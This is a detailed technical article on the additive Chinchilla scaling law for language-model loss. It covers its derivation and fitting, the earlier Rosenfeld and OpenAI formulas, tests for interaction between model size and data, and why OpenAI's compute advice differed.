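# The additive Chinchilla scaling law: loss as separate model-size and data terms, and where it fails

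## What an additive law of model size and data claims

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's performance to the resources behind it, chiefly its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. Developers of large language models rely on these formulas because they can usually afford to train a very large model only once. They first train many small models and fit a curve to the results, then use it to estimate how well the large model will perform and how to divide its budget between size and data.

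The best-known of these formulas comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study. It expresses a language model's final training loss as the sum of a constant, a term that depends only on model size, and a term that depends only on the amount of data. The formula is commonly called the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test its conclusions, and it became the field's default. Later studies have found that model size and data interact in real training runs in ways that a sum of separate terms cannot express.

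### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

N is the number of parameters in a model, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many positions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 2.5 nats means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 8% (as a geometric mean), and a loss of 2.1 nats means about 12%, so lower is better and a difference of a few tenths of a nat is large.

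Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (roughly, additions and multiplications) in a training run. It is usually estimated as C ≈ 6ND, a formula that goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 OpenAI study by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass takes 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, each with the same number of operations. One computes the gradient with respect to the parameters, and the other computes the gradient with respect to the layer's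 inputs, which the earlier layers need. The backward pass therefore adds 4N operations, for a total of 6N per token. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, 6ND is about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

The estimate leaves out the part of the attention mechanism that compares tokens with one another, whose share of the compute grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. By the guide's arithmetic, this part uses as much compute as everything else only when the text's length in tokens is about eight times the model's width, or around 64,000 tokens for a model of width 8,000. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND, so the estimate is fine for their runs. It needs more care with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters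 on each token. The definition of N also varies. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted them.

### The formula and where its additivity comes from

A power law is a relationship of the form f(x) = ax⁻ᵏ. Multiplying x by a given factor changes f by a fixed ratio, whatever the starting value of x. With k = 0.34, each tenfold increase in x reduces f to 46% of its previous value. f keeps falling as x grows, but each tenfold increase lowers it by a smaller absolute amount than the one before. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers and found that 45 used a power law to quantify their scaling trends.

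The additive law puts two power laws on top of a constant:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data because even an ideal predictor would often be unsure of the next token. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, because even a perfectly trained transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, since the model takes a limited number of learning steps on a limited sample of text.

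Hoffmann and colleagues motivated this form with a decomposition from learning theory. Write f* for the best possible predictor, f_N for the best transformer with N parameters, and f_N,D for the model that one pass over D tokens actually produces. Then

L(f_N,D) = L(f*) + [L(f_N) − L(f*)] + [L(f_N,D) − L(f_N)]

This is true of any model because the intermediate quantities cancel. The last bracket measures how far a training run falls short of the best model of its size, and the algebra allows that shortfall to depend on N as well as D. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that it depends on D alone, because known convergence rates for the type of optimisation involved do not depend on the number of dimensions. That is a reasonable starting point, but the theory describes real transformers only loosely. It suggests an exponent of 1/2 for the size term (in two-layer networks) and at most 1/2 for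 the data term, and the fitted exponents were about 0.34 and 0.28.

### The same gain at every data budget

A small worked example shows how strong the assumption is. Take the coefficients of the 2022 fit, E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. (The paper prints the exponents as 0.34 and 0.28; Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the longer values in comments in its source files.) The size term is 0.360 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.165 for one with 10 billion. The data term is 0.477 at 20 billion tokens and 0.248 at 200 billion. Each predicted loss is 1.69 plus one number from each pair:

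| | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters | Saving from the larger model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 billion tokens | 2.527 | 2.332 | 0.195 |
| 200 billion tokens | 2.298 | 2.102 | 0.195 |
| Saving from more data | 0.230 | 0.230 | |

(The savings are differences of the unrounded losses.)

The larger model's loss is 0.195 nats lower in both rows because the data term is the same for both models in a row and cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. Likewise, in each column, ten times the data lowers the loss by 0.230 nats. The formula predicts the same reduction for a model with a million parameters and one with a trillion, which is hard to believe for the million-parameter model.

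The slope of the loss with respect to model size is ∂L/∂N = −αA/N^(α+1). It doesn't contain D, so differentiating again with respect to D gives ∂²L/∂N∂D = 0. This mixed derivative measures how the benefit of a slightly larger model changes as data grows. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, that it is exactly zero for any law of the form L = E + f(N) + g(D), whatever f and g are. Even if one refits the coefficients or replaces both power laws with something more flexible, the larger model will still reduce the loss by the same amount in every row.

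Additivity concerns only how N and D affect the loss. The two are still linked when someone plans a training run, because C is proportional to their product, so at a fixed C a larger model has to train on less data. The upper right and lower left cells of the table both require 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, and the formula predicts a lower loss for the smaller model with more data, 2.298 against 2.332.

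### Testing for an interaction

The table also supplies a test that needs no curve fitting at all. Train the four models, compute the saving from the larger model at each data budget, and subtract one saving from the other:

Δ = [L(N₁, D₂) − L(N₂, D₂)] − [L(N₁, D₁) − L(N₂, D₁)]

where N₂ is the larger model and D₂ the larger data budget. Under any additive law this difference of differences is zero. If it is not zero, and noise cannot account for it, then N and D interact. A positive Δ means that a bigger model gains more when there is more data, and it corresponds to a negative mixed derivative (Δ is minus the mixed derivative summed over the rectangle between the four runs). Suppose that the run with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens reached 2.062 instead of the predicted 2.102, and the other three landed exactly on their predictions. The larger model would then save about 0.235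 nats in the lower row against 0.195 in the upper one, and Δ would be 0.04.

Intuitively, extra data should help a large model more than a small one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, point out that a sufficiently small model cannot absorb what even a modest dataset offers, while a large model can use more. They compared losses at different data budgets for models from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the gap between budgets widened as the models grew. Their runs made several passes over small datasets, and the budgets count unique tokens, so the setting differs from Chinchilla's. Videau and colleagues estimated the mixed derivative directly from an existing set of 404 training runs and found it non-zero throughout, and mostly negative.

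The test needs runs that vary N and D separately. Many developers scale both together at a constant ratio, and such runs carry almost no information about an interaction. In the table, the two runs at 20 tokens per parameter are the upper left and lower right cells, and the loss falls by 0.425 nats between them. Those two runs alone can't show how much of the drop comes from the model, the data or the combination. A derivation in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that the problem persists with many runs at a fixed ratio, and that adding an explicit interaction term to the formula makes the coefficients even harder to separate. Grids, which are sets of runs that cover many combinations of N and D, are therefore important.

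Noise and uneven tuning can also distort Δ. Because Δ combines four measured losses, an independent random error of 0.01 nats in each gives Δ an error of 0.02 nats. Uneven tuning is worse, because it can imitate an interaction. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, found that the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) falls with model size, roughly as N^−0.42, and that the best batch size (how much text goes into each step) rises with data, roughly as D^0.46. If an experimenter uses the same settings for all four runs, they will probably suit some runs worse than others, and the resulting differences in loss will affect Δ.

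The test also depends on how one measures the loss, because additivity is a claim about the loss in nats. In the example, the larger model lowers the loss by 7.7% at 20 billion tokens and by 8.5% at 200 billion, so a table of percentages would appear to show an interaction even though the formula has no coupling between its terms. Putting N and D on logarithmic axes doesn't affect the test, but taking the logarithm of the loss means testing a different claim.

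### How such a law can fail

A prediction from the additive law can be wrong because the coefficients are wrong, because the formula is wrong, or because the formula does not describe the outcome being predicted. These problems need different fixes, but people often fail to distinguish them when they say that Chinchilla scaling is "wrong".

Wrong coefficients are the mildest fault, and a better fit to the same runs corrects them. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. In the table, the same rounding would raise the data term at 20 billion tokens from 0.477 to 0.536, increasing both losses in that row by the same amount. The larger model's loss would still be 0.195 nats lower in each row, so the interaction test cannot detect the error.

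If the formula is wrong, no choice of coefficients will do. Go back to the imagined result of 2.062. The best additive fit to those four losses spreads the discrepancy evenly: it comes out 0.01 too high at the two corners with 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.01 too low at the two lopsided ones. Errors that change sign from corner to corner in this way are the mark of a missing interaction, and Videau and colleagues found this saddle-shaped pattern when they fitted the additive law to real grids. Ajroldi and colleagues, whose models ranged from 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters, likewise found that formulas with an explicit interaction did particularly well on runs with unusually little or unusually much data for the model's size. (An additive formula could also be wrong because f or g is not really a power law. Δ would be zero in that case, so a zero does not vindicate the whole formula.)

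In the formula, L is the loss at the end of training on data that the model sees no more than once. All the runs behind the 2022 analysis stopped short of one full pass over their data, and D counts fresh and repeated tokens alike. Loss after training on repeated data is therefore outside the formula's scope, as are accuracy on an exam and loss after further training on a specialised task. If the formula predicts one of these badly, that may be a good reason to build another formula, but it is weak evidence that the original was wrong about training loss.

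Interpolation means predicting the loss of runs inside the range of N and D used for the fit. Extrapolation means predicting the loss of runs beyond that range, with a larger model, more data or both. Developers want a scaling law for extrapolation. Percentage error is the gap between predicted and measured loss, divided by the measured loss, and studies usually report its average over a set of runs.

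An additive law that interpolates well may still extrapolate poorly. On the two grids that Videau and colleagues used, the law's average error was below 1% inside the fitted range and three to six times as large for runs well beyond it in both directions. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude one can safely extrapolate a scaling law. Percentages also make the errors look smaller than they are, because they are taken of the total loss, which includes the irreducible loss. At a loss of 2.1 nats, a 1% error is 0.021 nats, about a tenth of the reduction in loss that the formula predicts for a model ten times as large.

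## Two earlier laws: Rosenfeld's sum of 2019 and OpenAI's coupled form of 2020

Two ways of combining model size (N) and data (D) were published before Chinchilla. In 2019, a group at MIT, York University and Harvard fitted a sum of separate N and D terms, and in 2020, OpenAI published a formula in which N and D interact.

### A sum with a ceiling

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, set out to predict the error of a large network on a full dataset from small networks trained on parts of it. They first varied one quantity at a time. With the dataset fixed, error fell roughly as a power law in model size and then levelled off at a height that depended on the amount of data. With the model fixed, more data had the same effect, and the size of the model set the floor. The most general formula they wrote down to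 match both patterns let the coefficient and exponent of each term vary with the other quantity, which leaves room for almost any interaction. Then they simplified it by treating all four as constants. In the letters of the Chinchilla law, the result is

u = A/N^α + B/D^β + c

They offered this as a good approximation and did not claim that it was the true relationship.

A power law grows without limit as the model or dataset shrinks, while a real classifier does no worse than guessing. (With ten equally common classes, a random guess is wrong 90% of the time.) Rosenfeld's group therefore passed u through a function that levels off at ε₀, the error of random guessing:

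error = ε₀ · u / √(u² + η²)

The paper writes this with complex numbers, but it comes to the same thing. When u is much larger than the constant η, the fraction is close to 1 and the error stays at the guessing level. When u is much smaller than η, the error is close to ε₀u/η, so it is proportional to the sum. Strictly speaking, the ceiling makes N and D interact, since a tiny network stuck near guessing gains almost nothing from more data. The effect fades as the error falls, which leaves the additive law. (Some later laws for repeated data bring back a cap of this kind.)

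The tests covered six image-classification datasets (ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and smaller collections of textures, aircraft and human actions) and three language-modelling datasets (Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103). The largest language model was a transformer with 41 million parameters, trained on the 100 million words of WikiText-103. For each dataset, the team trained models at 42 to 49 combinations of model size and amount of data, with all other settings fixed, and fitted five or six free parameters.

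Rosenfeld and colleagues tested extrapolation on ImageNet by fitting the formula to networks with at most 1/16 of the full model's parameters and at most 1/8 of the images, then predicting every run that was larger in both respects. The mean error was 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. A similar test on WikiText-103 gave 0.5% and 1.7%. These averages keep the sign of each error, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, and the figures aren't directly comparable with the absolute percentage errors in later studies. Still, the formula extrapolated well from very small runs. They warned that it could fail when the small runs all perform close to random guessing and so provide little signal.

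The same paper already used the sum to divide compute between model size and data. For a fixed number of passes over the data, training compute is proportional to N times D, and the values of N and D that reach a given error with the least compute satisfy αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The parametric analysis by Hoffmann and colleagues balances the same two quantities. But D had a different meaning in 2019. It counted distinct examples, and the ImageNet networks went through theirs 90 times.

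### OpenAI's coupled law for a fixed dataset

Kaplan and colleagues worked on language alone and at a much larger scale, with up to 1.5 billion parameters (excluding embeddings) and 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss followed (N_c/N)^α_N when data was plentiful and (D_c/D)^α_D when the model was large, where N_c and D_c are fitted constants. This formula joins the two laws:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

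D is again the size of a fixed dataset. The team trained models on repeated passes over subsets of WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit. They used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to limit overfitting, and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text no longer fell. The formula therefore describes the best loss a model can reach with a limited amount of text. In the Chinchilla law, by contrast, D is the number of tokens processed in a training run without repeating any data.

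Three requirements determined the form of the formula. First, a change of tokenizer or vocabulary should only multiply the loss by a constant, which N_c and D_c can absorb. Second, the formula should reduce to the law for N with unlimited data, and to the law for D with an unlimited model. Third, when D is large, the loss should be expressible as a series in whole powers of 1/D, because overfitting comes from the random variation in a sample of text, which shrinks as 1/D.

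The exponents follow from these requirements. The data term inside the bracket must be D_c/D, with no exponent, to give whole powers of 1/D. The outer exponent must then be α_D so that the formula reduces to the data law for a very large model. The model term therefore needs the exponent α_N/α_D, which gives α_N when multiplied by the outer exponent. Kaplan and colleagues fitted α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103. They called the fit excellent except on the smallest subset, about 20 million tokens, where one pass took only 40 update steps.

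The outer exponent is what couples N and D. Write the bracket as u = f(N) + g(D), so that L = u^α_D. Differentiating once by each variable gives

∂²L/∂N∂D = α_D(α_D − 1) · u^(α_D − 2) · f′(N) · g′(D)

If α_D were 1, the mixed derivative would be zero and the law would be additive. With α_D = 0.103, the factor (α_D − 1) is negative. The slopes f′ and g′ are both negative, so their product is positive and the mixed derivative is negative. This means that increasing model size reduces loss more when there is more data.

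The coupling has a large effect. With 1 billion tokens, the fitted formula gives a loss of 2.957 for 100 million parameters and 2.794 for 1 billion, a reduction of 0.162 nats. With 10 billion tokens, the losses are 2.788 and 2.420, a reduction of 0.368. Much of this coupling may be specific to the setting, though, because a large model trained repeatedly on a small dataset overfits, and a single pass over fresh text largely avoids this.

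The fit also did not measure the strength of the coupling separately, because the formula has no free parameter for it. A footnote in the OpenAI paper gives a more symmetric version with its own outer exponent. The team decided against that version because it needs an extra parameter and cannot be expanded in whole powers of 1/D. (Videau and colleagues reintroduced a free outer exponent in 2026.) Kaplan and colleagues called the 1/D requirement speculative. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) point to earlier work in which one would expect fractional powers, and note that the literature never adopted the formula.

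*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* reports a recent comparison based on a refit to new runs. For runs away from the fitted ratios of tokens to parameters, OpenAI's coupled form explained 50% of the variation in loss on average, against 78% for the additive law. Part of the shortfall came from fits in which the optimisation routine never moved N_c and D_c from their starting values. Even so, the comparison shows that a formula with an interaction can predict worse than one without.

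### The additive formula behind OpenAI's compute advice

OpenAI's advice on dividing compute rested on a different formula. A run on a fixed compute budget usually stops long before the model has learned all it can, so Kaplan and colleagues modelled the loss by model size and number of training steps, with unlimited data:

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S_min)^α_S

S_min is the number of steps the run would need if each step used a very large batch of text. The fitted exponents were 0.077 for size and 0.76 for steps. This law is additive but, unlike Chinchilla's, has no constant term. It worked reasonably well because, after an early phase, the learning curves of small and large models had much the same shape. The additivity holds for steps but is only approximate for tokens, because converting steps into tokens requires the batch size, and the most efficient batch size in their account depends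 on the loss, which depends on N.

Loss at fixed compute is lowest when training stops with the step term at α_N/α_S, or about 10%, of the size term. The model is then still about 10% above the loss it would eventually reach. According to the formula, the best N grows as C^0.71. The team's fit to the best model at each budget in their runs gave C^0.73, which leaves about C^0.27 for data. Hoffmann and colleagues summarised this advice as a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as many tokens for ten times the compute. (A caption in the OpenAI paper rounds the factors to 5 and 2.) The advice helped to determine the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

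Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the two OpenAI formulas conflict at large scale. The coupled law implies that data must grow as N^0.74 to keep overfitting under control, which means C^0.54 along their recommended path. But that path increases data with only half that exponent, so at some compute budget the predicted loss drops below the minimum their data law allows for that much text. They estimated that this happens at about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that their laws must break down by then. Chinchilla's training run, at about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, falls within that range.

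### Why Chinchilla disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size N grows with compute C as C^0.46 to C^0.50, depending on the method, so ten times the compute should go to a model roughly three times as large, trained on roughly three times the data. They attributed the difference from OpenAI's result mainly to the learning rate. OpenAI lowered it gradually over about 130 billion tokens in its runs and used losses from partway through as the losses of shorter runs. Because the learning rate was still high at that point, these losses were worse than those of runs whose schedules ended there. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that most of OpenAI's runs used much smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own models had more than 500 million.

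Two studies from 2024 found other causes. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to OpenAI's exclusion of embeddings from its parameter counts. Embeddings make up a larger share of small models. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has 5.7 million in total, and one with 10 million has 20 million, so the total rises only 3.5 times when the non-embedding count rises tenfold. If data also rises 3.5 times, compute in OpenAI's accounting rises 35-fold, and the exponent for model size appears to be about 0.65 when the true one is 0.5. The best model for a given budget also shifts when the budget leaves out the embeddings. Pearce and Song rewrote Chinchilla's additive law in non-embedding parameters and simulated training curves for models of OpenAI's sizes. They got an exponent of 0.74 with the original coefficients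 and 0.78 with those of Besiroglu and colleagues. They also trained five tiny models, with at most 4.6 million parameters, and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced OpenAI's result by experiment and then corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs with models from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started from OpenAI's raw exponent of 0.88, which became 0.73 only after an adjustment for batch size. On RefinedWeb, a dataset of filtered web pages, they found:

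| Set-up | Exponent of best N | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's settings | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. OpenAI's warmup took about 1.6 billion tokens at every model size, so small models needed extra data to finish it. That inflated the best amount of data at low budgets and made it seem to grow slowly as budgets rose.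 The batch size was also too large for small models, which at their best budgets trained for only a few hundred steps.

Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed learning-rate decay as the cause, but it moved the exponent by only 0.03. The final set-up reached 0.497 with a constant learning rate, so the Chinchilla result doesn't require decay, although decay does lower the loss.

These explanations overlap, and the experimental one is more complete. Counting was the largest correction in the table, but it closed less than half of the gap. Pearce and Song did not identify the warmup problem. Porian and colleagues worked at roughly OpenAI's scale, with about a thousand times the compute of the tiny-model experiments. They tuned the optimizer on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which might favour that ratio, though a check of their tuning data suggested that the effect was small. Barkeshli and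 colleagues later reproduced the discrepancy in two-layer transformers by including or excluding the embeddings, which supports the counting explanation.

None of this tested whether N and D interact. Pearce and Song assumed the additive law to derive their result. Porian and colleagues looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each compute budget, which does not depend on an outer exponent because raising a sum to a positive power does not move its minimum. An additive law and a coupled version with the same inner terms therefore give the same best model size. Two of the three methods used by Hoffmann and colleagues did not need a joint formula for the loss. OpenAI's compute advice also came with an additive formula, so the dispute was about exponents, and better counting and tuning settled it. Chinchilla's success in dividing compute between model size and data is therefore weak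 evidence that the gain from more data is the same for every model size.

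## The 2022 Chinchilla fit and how it divided compute

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division of compute in three ways, only one of which used the additive law. The other two found the best model size directly from measured losses and produced closely matching results, while the formula gave smaller models and more data. Besiroglu and colleagues still consider the formula the most useful of the three results because it predicts the loss for any N and D, whereas the other methods only help someone who wants a compute-optimal model. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for longer because it is cheaper to run.

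### The training runs

The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The paper lists 50 model sizes, 34 of them above 500 million parameters. The text came from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news articles and code. Because no run made a full pass over the collection, the team could use the smoothed training loss to estimate the loss on unseen text.

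The Chinchilla team matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. The learning rate followed a cosine curve, declining smoothly to a tenth of its peak over a length that the experimenter has to choose before training starts. The team tried schedules up to five times as long as the training itself, and the final loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% too long. The mismatch was much larger in OpenAI's experiments, which used losses from partway through long runs. Porian and colleagues calculated that a schedule of 131 billion tokens has completed less than 1.5% of its decay after 10 billion tokens, and no compute-optimal run at the scales they studied used more than 10 billion.

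### Two estimates that need no formula for the loss

The paper's Approach 1 uses whole training curves. The team took model sizes from 70 million to 10 billion parameters and trained each with four schedule lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. They smoothed and interpolated the curves to get each run's loss at any compute level it had passed through. At each of 1,500 compute levels, they noted which model had the lowest loss and how many tokens it had processed. Fitting power laws to these points gave N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50. All the lowest-loss points came from the last 15% of a run, when the learning rate had almost finished falling.

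Approach 2 fixes the compute budget and varies model size. For each of nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations, the team trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, and gave each as many tokens as the budget allowed. At each budget, an intermediate size gave the lowest final loss, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones had processed too little text. The team fitted a parabola to loss against log N for each budget and took its lowest point as the best size. A power law through the nine best sizes gave N ∝ C^0.49. They repeated this with four budgets on each of two other datasets and got exponents of 0.50 on C4, a public collection of web text, and 0.53 on code from GitHub.

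Many laboratories have since adopted Approach 2, including Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft, according to Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. They tested it on noise-free losses computed from the additive law, where the right answer is known. At a fixed compute budget, the curve of loss against the logarithm of model size is symmetric only when α and β are equal. With Chinchilla's exponents it is slightly lopsided, so the minimum of the fitted parabola is slightly off from the true minimum. The error is the same factor at every budget, so the exponent is still correct. It is a few percent at most, even when the models range from one-sixteenth to sixteen times the best size.

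Badly placed runs cause larger errors. Czech and colleagues extrapolated from published runs for Meta's 2024 Llama 3 models to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Approach 2 put the best number of tokens about 60% higher than a direct fit of the additive law did. The two methods nearly agreed once the researchers removed budgets where the runs were off-centre or the valley had hardly any curvature. A disagreement between Approach 2 and the additive law therefore doesn't necessarily mean the law is wrong.

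Approach 3 fits the additive law to the final losses from both sets of runs and derives the best model size from the fitted coefficients. The projections in the table are for the compute budget of Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021 with 280 billion parameters, which the team put at 5.76 × 10²³ operations:

| Method | Exponent of best N | 10th to 90th percentile | Best N at Gopher's budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
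| Approach 1, training curves | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 | 67 billion |
| Approach 2, fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 | 63 billion |
| Approach 3, additive law | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 | 40 billion |

(The percentiles come from refitting to random samples of 80% of the data. The very narrow range for Approach 3 was a symptom of a fault in the fitting routine, as Besiroglu and colleagues later established.)

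### How N dropped out of the data term

An appendix to the paper derives the formula from the decomposition described earlier, which compares the ideal predictor, f*, the best transformer with N parameters, f_N, and the model that training produces, f_N,D. The loss of f*, called the Bayes risk, corresponds to E. The gap in loss between f* and f_N doesn't involve a dataset or a training procedure, so it depends only on N, and A/N^α is a guess at its form.

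The remaining gap measures how far training falls short of f_N:

L(f_N,D) − L(f_N)

Both models in this difference have N parameters. Changing N changes the starting point of training, the space it searches and the target it falls short of. By definition, this difference therefore depends on both N and D. The additive law replaces it with B/D^β, which depends only on D.

Hoffmann and colleagues dropped N from this gap because they expected the convergence rates of such training methods to be "dimension free", meaning that they don't depend on the number of parameters. They conclude: "hence we assume that the second term only depends on D". (They mean the last of the three terms.)

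For these rates they cite a survey by Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*. One of its basic theorems covers a method that repeatedly steps downhill on a convex function, which is a function without separate valleys to get stuck in. Suppose that the search region lies within a distance R of the starting point and that the slope never exceeds K. After t steps of a suitable size, the average of the points visited has a value that exceeds the minimum by at most

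RK/√t

The number of dimensions does not appear in the bound, so for the same R and K, the bound is the same for ten parameters as for ten billion.

That condition is a serious weakness in the argument. In a footnote, Bubeck warns that R and K may themselves depend on the dimension. If each of N parameters has to move a typical distance r during training, the total distance is r√N, so R grows with the size of the model unless the individual movements shrink. The gap could then close at the same rate for all models while its size varied from one model to another. The data term would have to be B(N)/D^β, with a coefficient that depends on N, and the law would no longer be additive. The theorem also concerns convex functions, and a transformer's loss is not a convex function of its parameters. Finally, the theorem gives only an upper bound, so two models can satisfy the same bound while one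 learns much faster than the other.

The 2022 analysis therefore assumed additivity. Its runs varied N and D separately, so they could have been used to test this assumption, but the paper does not compare the sum with any formula in which N and D interact.

### Fitting the five coefficients

The formula has five unknowns: E, A, B, α and β. For each run, the team took the difference r between the logarithm of the predicted loss and the logarithm of the measured loss. For small errors this is the relative error, so r = 0.01 means that the prediction is about 1% too high. They then searched for the coefficients that minimise the Huber loss over all runs, where

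Huber(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise

The Huber loss treats small errors as ordinary least squares does. Beyond the threshold δ, the penalty grows only in proportion to the error, so a few bad runs cannot dominate the fit. The team set δ = 0.001, which corresponds to an error of 0.1%, or 0.0025 nats at a loss of 2.5. By comparison, the additive law's average error on the grids that Videau and colleagues used was around 0.8%, even inside the fitted range. Most of the DeepMind runs probably had errors above the threshold too, in which case the fit behaved much like one that minimises the average absolute error.

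A, B and E must be positive, and A and B can differ by orders of magnitude from one plausible fit to another. The team therefore searched over their logarithms and computed the prediction as

log L = log[exp(log E) + exp(log A − α log N) + exp(log B − β log D)]

Czech and colleagues explain that this log-sum-exp form keeps the three coefficients positive without explicit limits, and that working with logarithms makes the problem numerically easier.

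The search used L-BFGS, an algorithm that moves downhill from a starting point and can end in a local minimum. To guard against this, the team tried every combination of five starting values each for α, β and log E and six each for log A and log B, which makes 4,500 starting points, and kept the best result. (The precaution did not help with a different problem: the algorithm stopped before it had converged.) The unrounded result was

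L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

According to this fit, halving the size term takes 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 11 times as many tokens. If both exponents were 1/2, the theoretical value used as a guide, each would take only four times as many.

### From the formula to a division of compute

The compute-optimal model has the lowest loss among all pairs with 6ND = C. Along this line D = C/(6N), so the loss becomes a function of N alone:

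L = E + A·N^−α + B·(6/C)^β·N^β

The size term falls as N grows. The data term rises, because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. At the minimum the slope is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and writing the result in terms of D again gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Divided by 100, the left side is the reduction in loss from 1% more parameters, and the right side is the reduction from 1% more tokens. Either increase requires 1% more compute. If one side were larger, a developer could lower the loss by moving compute towards that side.

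Substituting D = C/(6N) once more and collecting the powers of N gives N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)·(C/6)^β. The solution is

N_opt = G·(C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^b

with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β).

The closed form exists because each term is a power of a single variable. The balance condition then has N on one side and D on the other, and after the substitution it contains only one power of N, so taking a root solves it. If the slope with respect to N also contained D, finding the minimum would usually require numerical methods. Additivity alone doesn't guarantee a closed form, since an additive law with more complicated functions of N and D may also need a numerical solution. Additivity isn't necessary either. Videau and colleagues obtain the same closed form for their coupled law, because its outer exponent makes N and D interact but does not move the minimum.

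E does not affect the division of compute, since it is the same for every pair. The exponent a depends only on α and β, with β, the exponent of the data term, in the numerator. This is because when the data term falls quickly, a modest amount of extra text keeps the two terms in balance, and more of the additional compute can go to the model.

The fitted values give a = 0.2849/0.6241 ≈ 0.456 and b ≈ 0.544. Because b is larger than a, the optimal number of tokens per parameter rises with the compute budget C, as C^0.087. It is about 22 at 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, the smallest budget in Approach 2, and about 37 at 3 × 10²¹, the largest. The often-quoted rule of 20 tokens per parameter at every scale does not come from this fit, because a constant ratio would require α = β.

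### The formula at Gopher's budget

For C = 5.76 × 10²³, C/6 is 9.6 × 10²². The coefficients give G ≈ 1.30, so the best model has

N_opt ≈ 1.30 × (9.6 × 10²²)^0.4565 ≈ 40 billion parameters

and D_opt is 9.6 × 10²² divided by this number, or about 2.4 trillion tokens. That makes 59 tokens per parameter. The budget is almost 200 times the largest one in Approach 2, so this is a long extrapolation.

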